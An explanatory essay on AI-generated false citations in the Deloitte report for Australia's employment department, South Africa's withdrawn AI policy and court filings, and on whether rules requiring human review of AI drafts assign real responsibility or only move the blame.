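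Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom-of-information law show that on 22 August it forwarded a journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and cited one of them on five pages. She had confirmed that neither existed, though she had written blog posts with similar titles and a book on the rule of law.

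Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case. The employment department had approved AI only for analysing computer code, and complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling it that AI had caused them. It asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the A$440,000 price reported by Newsday. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the whole report, and the firm then corrected the references and case summary but stood by its findings.

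In April 2026, South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for public comment, but withdrew it after News24 found that at least six of its 67 academic references were false. ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy* reports that the journals were real but their editors confirmed that the articles were not. *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that News24 called several of the journals fictitious. In Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026), the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, admits that his department missed the false references before publication.

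Courts have dealt with so many such filings that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of the decisions. In a 2025 English case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had no legal training.

Being caught once does not always make people check properly the next time. Masnick describes an example from June 2026 in *ai hallucinations*, a series of posts on the website Techdirt. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing invented cases, then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

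### Why these cases give a distorted picture

A nonexistent reference is unusually easy to expose. Anyone can search a library catalogue and write to the supposed author, as happened with Crawford's books, and the result is hard to dispute.

The journalist also questioned the Deloitte report's use of an article by Terry Carney. The report gave the wrong title and cited the article in support of a principle of software design, but the real article allegedly argued against the excessive use of conditions on benefits. This complaint is harder to settle, because searching for the title would reveal only that it was wrong, which is the smaller mistake. To decide whether the citation was misleading, someone would have to read the article and work out what the report had used it for.

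Rudge considered misquoting the judge more serious than the false references, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was following the law. In AM 920 The Answer's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, he also said that the report used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", cited but not read. Deloitte's statement that the corrections did not change its findings is compatible with his complaint, because findings that stay the same whichever books are cited probably did not depend on those books.

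False references are also easy to count. Researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency were incorrect. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, says that only five of 45 citations in a report by the consulting firm KPMG accurately pointed to real sources (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI*). GPTZero distinguishes invented references from garbled ones, whose sources a reader can often still find. ABP Live cites a *Nature* estimate that more than 2.5% of academic papers published in 2025 contained at least one possibly invented citation, up from 0.3% in 2024.

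Nobody has published comparable counts of wrong explanations, so these cases can't show whether invented sources are the main fault in AI drafts. They are also a poor guide to who finds errors. A specialist who knew the cited authors read Deloitte's report, and journalists read the South African policy. The circuit lesson plan has no footnotes, and its only readers may be the teacher and a class of ten-year-olds.

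### What the rules ask of the person who signs

Most current rules make someone responsible for the finished document. Few define how thoroughly that person has to review it.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it cover the circuit plan? |
|---|---|---|
| England's Department for Education, policy paper on generative AI | Staff check AI content for accuracy and suitability. The person who produces a document, and their organisation, remain responsible for it. | Yes, in England, but as guidance |
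| Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure | Whoever signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. | No |
| High Court of England and Wales, *Ayinde* judgment, June 2025 | Lawyers who research with AI check the results against authoritative sources. | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. | Normally no |
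| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, with an exception for reviewed text. | Normally no |

Rule 11 is much older than chatbots, and judges can apply it to an invented case whether a person or a program made it up. In the *Ayinde* judgment, which dealt with the 18 false authorities as well, the court also wanted the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure that lawyers check their research, because guidance alone had not been enough.

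Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to over-rely on its output. High-risk systems include those that decide on school admissions or evaluate learning outcomes, but usually not a chatbot that drafts a lesson. For systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks prevent one person from simply approving what the other has marked.

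These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Under Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, a publisher doesn't have to label a text as AI-written if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The article sets no minimum for how many errors the review must catch. A ministry in the EU could publish a report without a label even if the review missed every false reference, and readers would then have less reason to be suspicious.

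Clients can also write rules into contracts. The Canadian government began requiring bidders to disclose all intended uses of AI after false citations turned up in a health report that Deloitte wrote for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, according to *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. Disclosure would have helped the Australian department, which did not know that AI had been used in the footnotes.

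### Does a duty to review only move the blame?

Critics argue that such duties give an organisation someone to blame without giving that person the means to prevent errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

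In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty systems look safe and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works.

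Physicians who were qualified to judge replies to patients missed two-thirds of the faulty ones, and in Skitka's experiment, telling crews that they must check did not significantly reduce their errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends that developers and vendors explain their systems clearly. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that a decision aid can become a "moral buffer", letting users feel less responsible for how they use it. If so, the tool's design may weaken the sense of responsibility that a duty to sign is meant to create.

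Defenders of the duty can reply that someone has to answer for a document, and that a chatbot can't. A named person has a reason to check it and to refuse to sign. The experiments with accountable students suggest that this sometimes works. Lack of time is also a weak excuse in the cases with false references. At two minutes each, an official could have looked up all 67 references in the South African policy in 134 minutes, which is very little time for a national policy. The official would have needed a catalogue and some patience, but no knowledge of AI or law.

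This reply is convincing for references, dates and job titles, which a reviewer can compare with a standard, but it is much weaker for explanations. The languages teacher believes that the first bulb uses up some of the current, so she could read every line of the circuit plan and sign it in good faith. Threatening her with consequences might make her read the plan again, but it would not change her belief about the current.

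The dispute therefore depends partly on whether the duty also binds the organisation. In *A government used AI to write its AI regulations*, Maruccia quotes Malatsi promising "consequence management" for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. That may be fair if they had two free hours and skipped the check, but less fair if they had only an afternoon to approve the whole document. Article 26 of the EU AI Act goes some way towards the critics' position by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time and will not cover most lesson plans.

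A school can go further without waiting for a law. If the head wants the languages teacher to be responsible for what the plan teaches about electricity, the head can give her the 36 minutes she would need to look up the unfamiliar claims, or pay a physics teacher to read that part and sign for it. If the school can do neither, she would be safer teaching the lesson from the textbook.
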